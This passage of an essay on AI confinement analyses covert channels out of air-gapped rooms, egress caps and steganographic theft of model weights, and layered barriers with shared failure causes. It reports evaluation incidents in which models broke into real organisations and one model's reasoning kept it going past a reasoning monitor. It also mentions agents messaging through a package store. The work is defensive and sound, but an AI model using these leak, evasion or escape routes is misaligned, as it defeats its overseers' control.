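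Simulation may not fill the gap. Bird and Layzell argue, in an abstract reproduced in FoAM's *adaptive machines*, that only unconstrained physical systems in a real environment can build new sensors in this way. A simulation contains only the physics that someone put into it. An AI that simulated its own enclosure could find leaks that follow from effects it already knew about, but it would miss anything like the influence of Thompson's unwired cells.

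However, an AI might get some feedback from inside the enclosure. Computers contain temperature sensors, and BitWhisper used them to pass messages between neighboring machines. An AI that controlled both machines could experiment for as long as it liked. It also wouldn't need feedback to use a method that someone had already tested elsewhere. The transmitter in *ODINI* got no reply from its receiver, but it worked because the researchers had tested it in the laboratory first.

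### Sender, medium and receiver

Defenders can close a channel without predicting how an AI might exploit it. A channel needs a sender, a medium that carries the effect, and a receiver that responds to it, so disabling any one of the three closes the channel.

There seems to be no end to the possible senders, which so far include fans, disks, memory, video cables and charging phones, but far fewer media can carry their effects out of a room. These are electromagnetic fields (including radio, light and slow magnetic fields), vibration, heat, current in a wire, and matter that passes through a door, pipe or vent. A metal shell weakens radio waves regardless of their source. A room shielded against radio leaks in the 1990s would have weakened the signal from *RAMBO*, which Guri described in 2024. Guri and colleagues write in *ODINI* that such shielding makes most air-gap covert channels ineffective.

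The measurements in *RAMBO* give a rough idea of how much shielding and distance can do together. Half a meter from the computer, the signal was 38 decibels above the noise, which means it was about 6,300 times as strong. Guri puts the shielding effect of copper foil at over 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Behind that shield, the ratio of signal to noise, S/N, would be about 6 × 10⁻⁷. If B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies that the signal uses, the capacity is

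C = B log₂(1 + S/N).

With a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz, this comes to about 0.0009 bits per second, or 80 bits a day. If the receiver is 50 meters away instead of half a meter, the signal spreads over 10,000 times the area, and the capacity falls to about three bits a year.

Real rooms shield less well than this, because doors, seams and cable openings leak. A data center is also much louder than the single computers in these experiments. If 10,000 machines sent the same signal, their combined power would be about 10,000 times as great even if their waves didn't line up, and the AI could again send 80 bits a day. The keepers could cancel that gain with another 40 decibels of shielding.

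Slowly changing magnetic fields are harder to block. *ODINI* uses fields that change fewer than 50 times a second, and up to three millimeters of metal weakens them by at most 5 decibels. A compass still works inside a metal cage for the same reason. Distance protects against these fields because their strength falls with the cube of the distance, so at ten times the distance they are a thousandth as strong.

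Power lines have a similar weakness, since most power filters target much higher frequencies than *PowerHammer* uses. An AI that controlled a whole data center could signal even more slowly, and with far more power, by making thousands of machines go idle at once. To hide a 10-megawatt drop, the operators need a battery that can absorb about 3 kilowatt-hours if the drop lasts one second, or 10,000 kilowatt-hours if it lasts an hour. Or they can burn the unused power in heaters, so that the building always draws the same amount. This is Lampson's remedy of padding the load, and it also keeps the building's total heat output constant.

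Keepers can try to detect signals or drown them out, but these methods are less dependable than a wall. Guri reports that monitoring for suspicious emissions produces many false alarms, because normal computers constantly emit similar signals. A program that jams the signal with random activity slows the computer down, and malware with enough privileges can switch the program off.

Removing receivers also helps. Keepers can ban phones and watches from the building and keep other people's equipment at a distance. Sun and colleagues point out that the rules for air-gapped sites focus on the isolated computers and don't yet require anyone to remove commercial radio devices within about 100 meters.

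None of this reduces the leak to zero. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor everything that enters and leaves a group of AI computers, calls it "likely futile" to make leaking even single bits impossible. But a channel that carries three bits a year only multiplies the 2^n bound by eight, even if nobody ever discovers it. This argument assumes that the list of media is complete, which is a much safer assumption than that someone has thought of every possible sender.

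### The draft SL5 standard

In March 2026 a non-profit group published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a plan for isolating the most valuable AI models in this way. It sets out what a company would need for "Security Level 5", a term from a 2024 RAND Corporation report. A company at this level could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hackers. The draft compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, so the first version focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

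Under the plan, the company develops, trains and uses its models on an air-gapped network. Inside that network are smaller "Weight Enclaves", which hold the machines with direct access to the weights. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, run only code that the company has tested and signed, and have a physical cap on outgoing data.

All equipment on the network stands in rooms whose walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that muffles sound and blocks radio signals. The draft bans wireless devices, and it bans windows except where safety codes require them. Those windows must stay shut and have shielding against radio and light. Special power equipment prevents outsiders from learning anything from the power line. In the enclaves, the computer racks get their own layer of shielding. These rules would weaken the signals from *RAMBO*, *SmartAttack* and *TEMPEST-LoRa* even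 if the builders did not know about those attacks.

An air-gapped network can span several cities, so it is less isolated than the term suggests. Encrypted lines may connect its data centers to one another and to remote offices, for example in San Francisco. Encryption hides a message's content, but not necessarily its timing or length. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can adequately secure such long-distance lines against a nation-state.

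They also state that this version includes no measures specific to misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They class a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems as an insider threat, and expect defenses against hostile states to cover much of the problem.

It is reasonable to expect shielding against spies to work against an AI too, since a wall weakens a signal whoever sends it. An AI acting alone is in one respect an easier opponent, because it can't park a van full of receivers outside as a state can. But defenses against spies carry over less well inside the building. The draft foresees automated AI research as a primary use, with models writing experiments and running them in restricted environments on the outer network. Background checks may keep a spy from being hired, but the staff want to use the model, and they read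 what it writes.

### The people who go in and out

Shielding does not remove the people who work on the system, and *The AGI Containment Problem* warns that developers may create unintended connections to get around technical problems. An air gap gives them many reasons to do this, since every software update and result has to cross it by some special route.

The SL5 draft lets only people with its highest clearance enter the shielded rooms without an escort, and requires at least two of them to be present. This makes it harder for one person to copy data onto portable storage devices, as Edward Snowden reportedly did with classified documents at the US National Security Agency. It offers less protection against persuasion, because the same argument may convince both people.

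An AI can also use people without persuading them of anything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a "failure channel", in which a system doesn't respond to certain inputs and passes this off as a hardware or software fault. In a data center, a technician may respond to the fault by replacing a part and carrying the old one out of the building. If an AI can choose which of 1,000 machines appears to fail, each failure conveys about ten bits to whoever sees the repair list. Keepers can reduce these leaks by leaving broken machines in place until a fixed date and destroying old parts inside the building, but staff can still learn from the repair list which machines appeared to fail.

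Keepers could go further and put the operator in the shielded room with the AI, then switch the AI off before anyone opens the door. The AI couldn't follow up on anything it had started, but the operator would still remember what it said after leaving the room.

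## What do limits on outgoing data protect, and what do they leave open?

A company that sells access to an AI can't confine the AI's output to a shielded room or limit it to a few bits, because customers need to receive the answers. But it can still protect the weights, which are far larger than any one answer, with an egress limit, a hard cap on how much data may leave a facility or machine in a given time. If the cap is low enough, even someone who controls every computer in the data center can't send the weights out while they are still worth having.

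The time a theft would take is the size of the weights divided by the cap on outgoing data. A trillion weights stored at 8 bits each occupy 1,000 gigabytes, so copying them out would take 10 days under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, or about 2.7 years under a cap of one gigabyte a day.

Like the cap on an oracle's answers, a cap on outgoing data limits even methods nobody has thought of, because every byte counts toward it however an attacker disguises it. The device that enforces the cap only has to count bytes, so it can be simple hardware that the machines inside can't reprogram. Information hidden in timing also matters much less than it does for an oracle. If an attacker can hide ten bits in the departure time of a 12,000-bit packet, the leak grows by less than 0.1%.

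But the cap covers only the data that passes through it, and someone could carry out a one-terabyte drive in a pocket. The fastest radio channel in the experiments on isolated computers could carry about 3.2 gigabytes a day, roughly three times what a one-gigabyte cap allows over the wire. A very low cap therefore protects little unless the building also has shielding and guards who check what people carry out.

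### From a proposal to a draft standard

In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on what it would take to protect weights from a range of attackers. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed, also in 2024, capping uploads from the servers that run a model at the minimum customers need.

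*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published in May 2025, announced that Anthropic had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". These depend partly on detection, because security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is stealing model weights. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult. Its full report on these protections called the egress controls more experimental than its other measures, most of which were standard practice elsewhere. The report also described them as a step toward air-gapped networks, which Anthropic thought might eventually be necessary.

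To cap its outgoing data, a company has to find out where that data leaves. Anthropic reports that this work improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Against unforeseen channels, finding the exits may be as valuable as the cap itself, since a cap doesn't limit data leaving through an exit it doesn't cover.

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic claimed only that the controls make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It gave no figure for the limit. Its protections as a whole were not intended to stop nation-states that develop new attack methods, or sophisticated insiders.

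The more ambitious SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, would have hardware enforce the cap at the boundary of each Weight Enclave, so that it holds even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the attack. A company would set the limit based on the size of its model and how long stealing it should take. The draft explicitly assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. If they aren't, the company needs other controls.

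Anything too large for the cap has to leave on encrypted physical media. This seriously restricts a company that trains one model across several data centers, because the sites constantly exchange large updates. Thiergart and colleagues think such training may be infeasible. They speculate that sites could instead exchange updates once a day on hand-carried drives.

### Customers' text and compressed weights

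The assumption that a model's weights are much larger than its outgoing traffic may not hold for a popular model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a one-terabyte model whose customers generate about a terabyte of traffic a day. Under a cap just high enough to serve those customers, the weights could leave in about a day.

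In practice the cap has to be higher still, to allow for peaks in traffic. Dividing the customers among many sites doesn't help against an attacker who has broken into all of them. If a hundred sites each have a cap of one gigabyte a day, the attacker can take a different hundredth of the weights from each and have all of them in 10 days.

An attacker who used the entire capacity would be noticed, because customers would stop getting answers. A more careful attacker uses steganography, which hides data in ordinary-looking messages. For example, a compromised server could send one bit by choosing between "big" and "large". The attacker opens accounts with the AI service, and the server hides pieces of the weights in its answers to those accounts.

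Brown and colleagues estimate how many days this takes:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s).

M is the size of the weights in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each output that can carry hidden data. Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. They assume that an attacker could run up to 200,000 accounts without attracting suspicion and hide data in up to a tenth of the output. With those upper limits, the formula gives these times:

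| What each account receives per day | Weights at full size | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The above plus one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| The above plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The above plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

Slow thefts give defenders more time to notice. If we assume they have a 0.1% chance of catching the attacker each day, compression raises the chance that a text-only theft succeeds from 0.25% to 83%, because the theft takes less time.

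Whether 32-fold compression is realistic depends on what the compressed model is needed for. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to run quickly and well. A thief can accept a version that barely works and repair it later. Brown and colleagues divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a shared table, so they stored little more than the positions in the table. After unpacking the weights, they trained the model further to restore what it had lost.

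This worked well on a small model with 1.5 billion weights. They cut it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which they call 16-fold compression, though the ratio is closer to 14. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The repair used a billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), about 0.01% of the model's original training data. When they applied the same repair to random weights, the score was 25.6%, about what guessing would give, so the compressed weights had preserved the model's knowledge.

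The results for larger models are less clear. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, although its repair used only a twentieth as much text. At 3 bits per weight, the model scored 65.5%. For a model with 70 billion weights, Brown and colleagues suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible, because the unpacked weights stayed very close to the originals. But the team lacked the computing resources to test whether the unpacked model still worked.

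If a trillion-weight model could be usefully compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, it would shrink from one terabyte to 144 gigabytes. Copying it out would then take about a day and a half under the cap of 100 gigabytes a day, or just under five months under the cap of one gigabyte a day. A company should therefore base its cap on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, but nobody knows that size for the largest models. An AI copying itself out would also need someone outside to unpack and retrain the copy. A state that had helped with the theft could easily do this, but an AI without accomplices would have to arrange it.

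Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression made its weights only 3–10% harder to compress. Another defense regularly rearranges the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. They found how an attacker could undo this for a single layer, but recovering a whole model seemed much harder. They favored hiding a mark in the weights that records where and when a copy originated. The mark takes few resources and survived further training, but it helps only after the weights have been stolen.

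### Making room for a lower cap

Companies can also shrink the legitimate traffic. One way is to compress text with a second language model that wouldn't be a great loss if someone stole it. Copies of this weaker model run on both sides of the boundary and predict each token of the answer. If the weaker model gave the correct token a probability p, sending that token takes about −log₂ p bits. A token that it considered 90% likely costs only 0.15 bits. Language models can shrink ordinary text to roughly a tenth of its size in this way, so the company with a terabyte of traffic could lower its cap to 100 gigabytes a day. (A more extreme method sends only a strong model's yes/no answers to a weaker model's questions.)

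The company doesn't need to trust the compressor inside, because the device at the boundary still counts bits even if an attacker takes the compressor over. But the decompressor outside is more complicated than a program that just displays text, and an attacker inside controls what it reads.

The SL5 draft also suggests reducing outgoing data by removing the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, combining many results into one, or keeping programs that need a lot of data inside the enclave. Brown and colleagues point out that the servers holding the weights could send only text to separate servers that turn it into speech or images. The cap on the servers holding the weights could then stay at the level in the top row of the table, even for a service that offers video.

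Another approach reduces how much an attacker can hide in outgoing traffic without limiting the amount of traffic. A language model picks each token partly at random, using numbers derived from a starting value called a seed. Rerunning the same model with the same prompt and seed should give nearly the same answer. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, rounding differences between runs left only about 2% of tokens undetermined. A trusted computer can therefore rerun a random sample of answers and flag any token that the model should not have produced.

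An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to hide data in the small differences between honest runs. For one model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues found that this leaves the attacker less than 0.5% of the output's capacity. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. A company that replaces its best model every few months might not mind much if someone acquired an old one after that long. The estimate assumes the attacker can't corrupt the trusted computer, predict which answers it will check, or use side channels. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that an attacker might find prompts that leave more tokens undetermined.

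A more basic limitation for AI confinement is that the method detects tampering with the machines that run the model, but not anything the model does when it runs normally. If the model hides a message in its answer, a second run with the same seed will produce the same hidden message, so the two answers will match.

The check also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm, because honest answers contain some mismatches too. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested an alarm that sounds at the first token rated dangerous under Rinberg and colleagues' method. It sounded for nearly every series of honest answers and missed the simpler of two attacks. The paper's own method adds up weak evidence over many answers. It caught the simpler attack on all four models tested, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and raised no alarms on honest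 answers.

A stronger attacker knows the seed and changes a token only where two choices are almost tied, because honest runs also differ there. The method always caught this attacker leaking 0.026 bits per token on one model, but on another it missed a leak of 0.030 bits per token in all 1,000 simulated series of 250 answers.

### What fits into 0.02 bits per token

If an attacker hides only 0.02 bits per token, a million tokens (about 750,000 words) carry 20,000 hidden bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. The terabyte of weights is 400 million times larger.

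| Hidden message | Size in bits | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random 16-character password | 105 | about 5,000 |
| Encryption key | 256 | about 13,000 |
| The Slammer worm | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| A page of text | 24,000 | 1.2 million |
| One terabyte of weights | 8 trillion | 400 trillion |

If a company sends out a terabyte of text a day, or about 250 billion tokens, leaking the data in the table's last row takes more than four years, even if the attacker uses every token. Leaking the data in the first row takes less than a day's worth of answers to a single customer who reads ten pages a day. According to Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, leak rates this low may hinder the theft of weights but don't protect small secrets.

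A small secret can also defeat the cap. If the password belongs to an administrator who can raise the limit, the attacker has to wait only a day before they can send the weights out at full speed. This is a good reason to build the limit into hardware that nobody can adjust remotely.

Some of what makes a model valuable also takes up little data. Another RAND report, on protecting algorithmic insights, considers the ideas that let companies train better models with the same computing power. Each year, these ideas have had roughly the same effect as tripling computing power. Unlike weights, they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A rival who learns a few of them may be able to train a similar model without stealing any weights.

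### Influence under the cap

Under a cap of one gigabyte a day, an AI would need 2.7 years to send out a terabyte of weights, but it could still send out about 330,000 pages of text every day. Hidden messages in that text are useful to the AI only if someone or something outside can decode them. But the AI can also influence people with what it writes openly, perhaps with a single persuasive page.

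Compressing text doesn't limit an AI's influence on its readers. If a company compresses the text to a tenth of its size and lowers its cap on outgoing data by the same factor, sending out the model's weights takes ten times as long, but customers read the same words. To limit influence, the company has to count the messages the AI could choose from, and compression doesn't change that number.

The 2^n bound is useful only at limits far lower than those needed to prevent theft of the weights. If a random message carries a one-in-a-million risk, the bound stops giving any protection at 20 bits, whereas a cap of one gigabyte a day allows eight billion. Lowering the cap by a factor of a thousand would make stealing the weights practically impossible, but it would still let out a short book every day.

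One of the SL5 draft's proposals for saving bandwidth has the same gap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the most capable models could send high-level plans for experiments out of the enclave for less capable models to carry out. This saves a lot of bandwidth, since a plan may fit on one page. But if the capable model has goals of its own, it can steer the research most through the plan, and the models that carry it out may be the least able to notice.

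An AI may also have no need to leave. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers a "rogue internal deployment", in which a model runs on the company's own computers outside its monitoring. Such a model would already have the weights and the hardware to run them, and a limit on outgoing data would not affect its access to either.

The same report discusses how harmful plans might spread from one copy of the model to others, for example through code or internal messages. To catch this, Anthropic relies on reading what the models write. It considers the remaining risk low, partly because recent models often struggle to write in complex codes that a monitor can't decipher, but it acknowledges that models might discover channels that nobody monitors. OpenAI's agents did something similar in 2026 when they turned a package store into a message board. A cap on outgoing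 data would not have counted those messages, because they could reach the other agents without being sent outside.

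## Do several barriers hold better than one?

Keepers can cover more gaps by combining measures, because each measure leaves some channels open. A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop a page of persuasive text, limiting the AI to one-bit answers doesn't stop it from signaling over the power line, and a shielded room doesn't stop a technician from carrying data out on a drive. Keepers can also put several barriers across the same gap, so that an AI that gets past one still faces the next.

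Barriers protect much better when the AI has to get past all of them than when each guards a separate exit. If three barriers fail independently, each once in 100 attempts, an AI that has to get past all three succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the three guard separate exits, the AI needs only one of them to fail, and its chance is about 3%. An AI that finds an unforeseen channel may not have to pass any of the three.

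### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying the barriers' failure rates also gives the wrong answer if they fail for the same reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety measures that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the measures always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single measure.

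Most real barriers fall somewhere in between. A common-cause failure is a single fault or weakness that defeats several barriers at once. In machinery, according to ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, typical causes include vibration, temperature, contamination and poor maintenance. The beta-factor model, which reliability engineers use to estimate the damage, assumes that a fraction β of each barrier's failures come from causes that defeat every barrier at once. If each of n barriers fails with probability p, then

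P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

With p at 1% and β at 5%, the first term is 5 in 10,000. For three barriers the second term is less than one in a million, so nearly all the risk comes from shared causes.

| Barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 |

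The three barriers are about 500 times more likely to fail together than they would be if their failures were independent, and a fourth of the same kind would barely reduce the risk. A fourth barrier that fails one time in ten, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the risk to 1 in 20,000. A mediocre barrier with different weaknesses can therefore reduce the risk more than a good one that shares the weaknesses of the first three.

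The 5% figure is realistic for some industrial equipment. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, list estimates for redundant parts in US nuclear plants. In data from 1980 to 1995, both parts failed in 4.7% of failure events in pairs. Estimates from later data range from 1.8% to 4.1%. In groups of three, all three failed in 2.6% of events in the older data and less than 1% in the later data.

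The beta-factor model is too pessimistic about large groups, because a shared cause doesn't always disable every part. Among the common-cause events that Ma and colleagues list for 1995 to 2005, 25 of the 80 in pairs disabled both parts completely, but only 2 of the 59 in groups of four disabled all four. This evidence may not carry over to AI confinement, which lacks nuclear engineering's decades of failure records and has to contain a system that may be looking for a way out.

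Keepers can't easily measure how often their barriers all fail together. A few hundred attempts can show that one barrier fails about once in 100 times, but it takes about three million to show that three fail together only once in a million times. A quoted rate of "one in a million" for several barriers therefore almost certainly comes from multiplying their individual failure rates, which assumes that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify this assumption at very low failure rates.

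### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Many of the barriers around an AI are software, which doesn't wear out. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that physical wear makes hardware parts fail independently enough for spares to help a great deal, but that faults in a program's design don't automatically have the same independence. Since the late 1970s, some engineers have hoped to get it through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer.

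*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

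Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, but this happened 1,255 times. Three or more would have failed together less than once, but they did 704 times. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed.

About half of the faults turned up in more than one version. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. Some parts of a problem seem to be hard for nearly everyone.

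Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had tested casual classroom programming. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also said the critics had counted identical faults, although two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had used a method close to the critics' own and had also found evidence against independent failures.

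Redundancy still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. On average, a vote among three of their versions failed about 17 times less often than a single version, though with independent failures it would have failed roughly 600 times less often. The exact numbers don't apply to AI confinement, because the experiment covered just one short program and because a vote fails when two of three versions fail, while stacked barriers fail only when all of them do. But the reason for the shared failures probably does apply.

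Interest in N-version programming has revived because AI has made programs cheap to write, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Keepers could now ask a model for ten versions of an output gate. But if the same model writes all ten, they may share the same errors. If that model is the one the keepers want to confine, it could deliberately put the same vulnerability in every version.

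### An opponent that searches

Knight and Leveson used random inputs, so the input that defeated eight versions came up only twice in a million tests. An enemy who could choose the radar reflections would need to find only one such input and could then use it every time. When an opponent is searching for weaknesses, how often a weakness comes up by chance matters much less than whether the opponent can find it.

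An opponent may not need the barriers to share a weakness. In 2026, a false proof got past two separate proof checkers by exploiting an unrelated bug in each. A random mistake would almost never trigger both bugs, but someone who knows about them can write a proof that does.

An AI may also be able to get past the barriers one at a time. If a vault has three locks, each with 100 possible keys, a thief who learns nothing until all three keys are right may have to try a million combinations. He needs at most 300 tries if each lock opens separately. Software barriers often resemble the separate locks. An AI that has broken out of its own program can examine the computer before it attacks the next barrier, and an error message may show why an attempt failed.

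### When a failed attempt ends the game

The thief with 300 keys makes a lot of noise. If the keepers notice a wrong key and stop him for good, he can no longer try every key. Let d be the chance that they notice each wrong one. His chance of opening one lock before they catch him is then

(1 − (1 − d)^100) / (100d),

and his chance of opening all three is the cube of this.

| Chance of noticing each wrong key | Thief opens one lock | Thief opens all three |
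|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2% | 8 in a million |
| 100% | 1% | 1 in a million |

If the keepers notice every wrong key, the thief's chance returns to the original one in a million. Even keepers who notice only one wrong key in ten get a lot of protection, and each extra lock makes the thief's chance ten times smaller. Thiergart and colleagues give a similar reason in their SL5 draft for surrounding the shielded rooms with fences and guarded areas, which raise the chance of detecting intruders before they reach the rooms.

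This works only if the AI has to make mistakes. An AI that knows which software its keepers use might find a flaw by reasoning about the code and succeed on its first attempt.

The number of runs also has to be limited, because each run gives the AI another chance to escape. AI companies run the same tests thousands of times, often with the same model. If the barriers all fail together once in a million runs, the AI has a 13% chance of escaping at least once in 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic reviewed after the OpenAI incident. If they fail together in 5 of every 10,000 runs, the expected number of escapes is about 70.

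If the keepers respond to a failed attempt by training the model not to repeat it, the model may become better at avoiding detection. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that it modified a monitor for its training environments so that it wouldn't give models an incentive to evade it.

### One misunderstanding, several missing layers

The people running the confinement also have to monitor it. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had broken into real organizations during tests. An outside firm, Irregular, had built simulated networks where the models had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's instructions told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

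Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic learned of these incidents only when it reviewed its records. The two organizations it could reach hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Irregular had built the environments for all four.

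Anthropic could have had several layers of defense: the lack of an outside connection, clear instructions, monitoring, and the safeguards that stop its released models from hacking. Everyone wrongly believed the environment was sealed, which weakened every layer. It seemed safe to run the models without the usual safeguards and leave most of the monitoring until afterwards. The models' instructions contained the same error, which gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic wrote in August that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

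The false instructions only partly explain the model's behavior. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue.

That bias can also defeat a second layer. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Other monitors had different weaknesses. The hacking safeguards on one released model would have blocked all three of the original incidents, and a separate filter for dangerous actions would have blocked two. This is encouraging evidence for using different kinds of monitor, although Anthropic already knew what the models had done when it ran the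 tests.

Anthropic now uses a real-time monitor that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person, so that a model can't keep trying after a failed attempt. It also asks its partners to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to let the model try to break out first, ideally inside a second sandbox. In an NPR report republished by BTPM, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that OpenAI could have had its agent look for flaws in the sandbox beforehand. A model that would try to escape might not report a flaw it finds, so it would be wise to have other models look too.

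### What the layers share

A false belief about a network is only one thing that several layers can have in common.

| Shared by the layers | How it can defeat several at once | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | One administrator can switch off several barriers | Require two people, and rotate the pairs |
| Suppliers | The same flawed chip or program sits in every layer | Buy from different companies |
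| Specification | Every layer correctly follows the same mistaken rule | Have separate people write the rules |
| Physical assumptions | An effect that nobody modelled reaches every layer | Use separate hardware, power and rooms |

The remedies are easy to carry out in name only. In one N-version experiment that Knight and Leveson describe, the programmers worked from three specifications in three different languages, but the same person had written all three, so any misunderstanding of the task could appear in each. Knight and Leveson also mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a system in which two were supposed to be spares.

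The SL5 draft requires data on an encrypted line between two sites to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. This follows the "Rule of Two" of the US National Security Agency (NSA). If one company's device has a bug or a hidden back door, the other should still keep the data secret.

Devices from different manufacturers may still use the same cipher or chip, and a single manufacturer could build two quite different devices. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion*, the NSA now accepts both layers from one manufacturer in a related program if the manufacturer can show that the layers' code is sufficiently independent.

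The rule mainly protects against someone who listens to the line or tampers with a supplier's products. An AI inside can still send signals through the timing of its encrypted messages. Variety also makes a system harder to run. According to the US government guidance that the draft builds on, diverse technology makes an attacker work harder, but the added complexity can lead to mistakes. Such a mistake could open a security hole that neither device had on its own.

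Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in a different set of layers, the techniques developers use to make a model behave well. They checked seven techniques against seven types of failure, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training. Three of the cheapest techniques train a model on ratings from people or another AI, or under a weaker system's supervision. All three are vulnerable to the same five types of failure, largely because they build on the same standard training process.

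The techniques with fewer of these weaknesses tend to be expensive. But Dung and Mai also found a promising pair with moderate costs. In one, two AIs debate in front of a judge, and in the other, researchers directly adjust a model's internal representations. Only one of the seven kinds of failure, a model learning the wrong general lesson from its training, clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai reached these judgments by argument, not experiment, and call the analysis exploratory. They don't directly discuss walls, wires or output gates, but their method would be easy to apply to those. A keeper could start by asking which barriers would still work if the staff, a supplier or the specification turned out to be wrong.

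### When the AI gets better at everything

A barrier's failure rate, treated as fixed so far, can rise as models improve. A sandbox that today's model escapes once in 100 attempts might hold a better model only half the time. If three barriers all weaken this much, the AI gets past all of them one time in eight, even if their failures are otherwise independent. Past failure rates are then of little use for predicting how often the next model will escape.

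An AI that is unexpectedly good at defeating one barrier is probably better at defeating the others too, so its capability is a common cause of failure. Suppose a new model faces three barriers that are otherwise independent. The keepers are 99% sure that each barrier will fail only once in 100 attempts, but there is a 1% chance that the model can beat each one half the time. On average, each barrier fails in about 1.5% of attempts, and multiplying the three averages gives a joint failure rate of about 3 in a million. The true rate is about 1 in 800, almost entirely because of the 1% chance that the keepers have underestimated the model.

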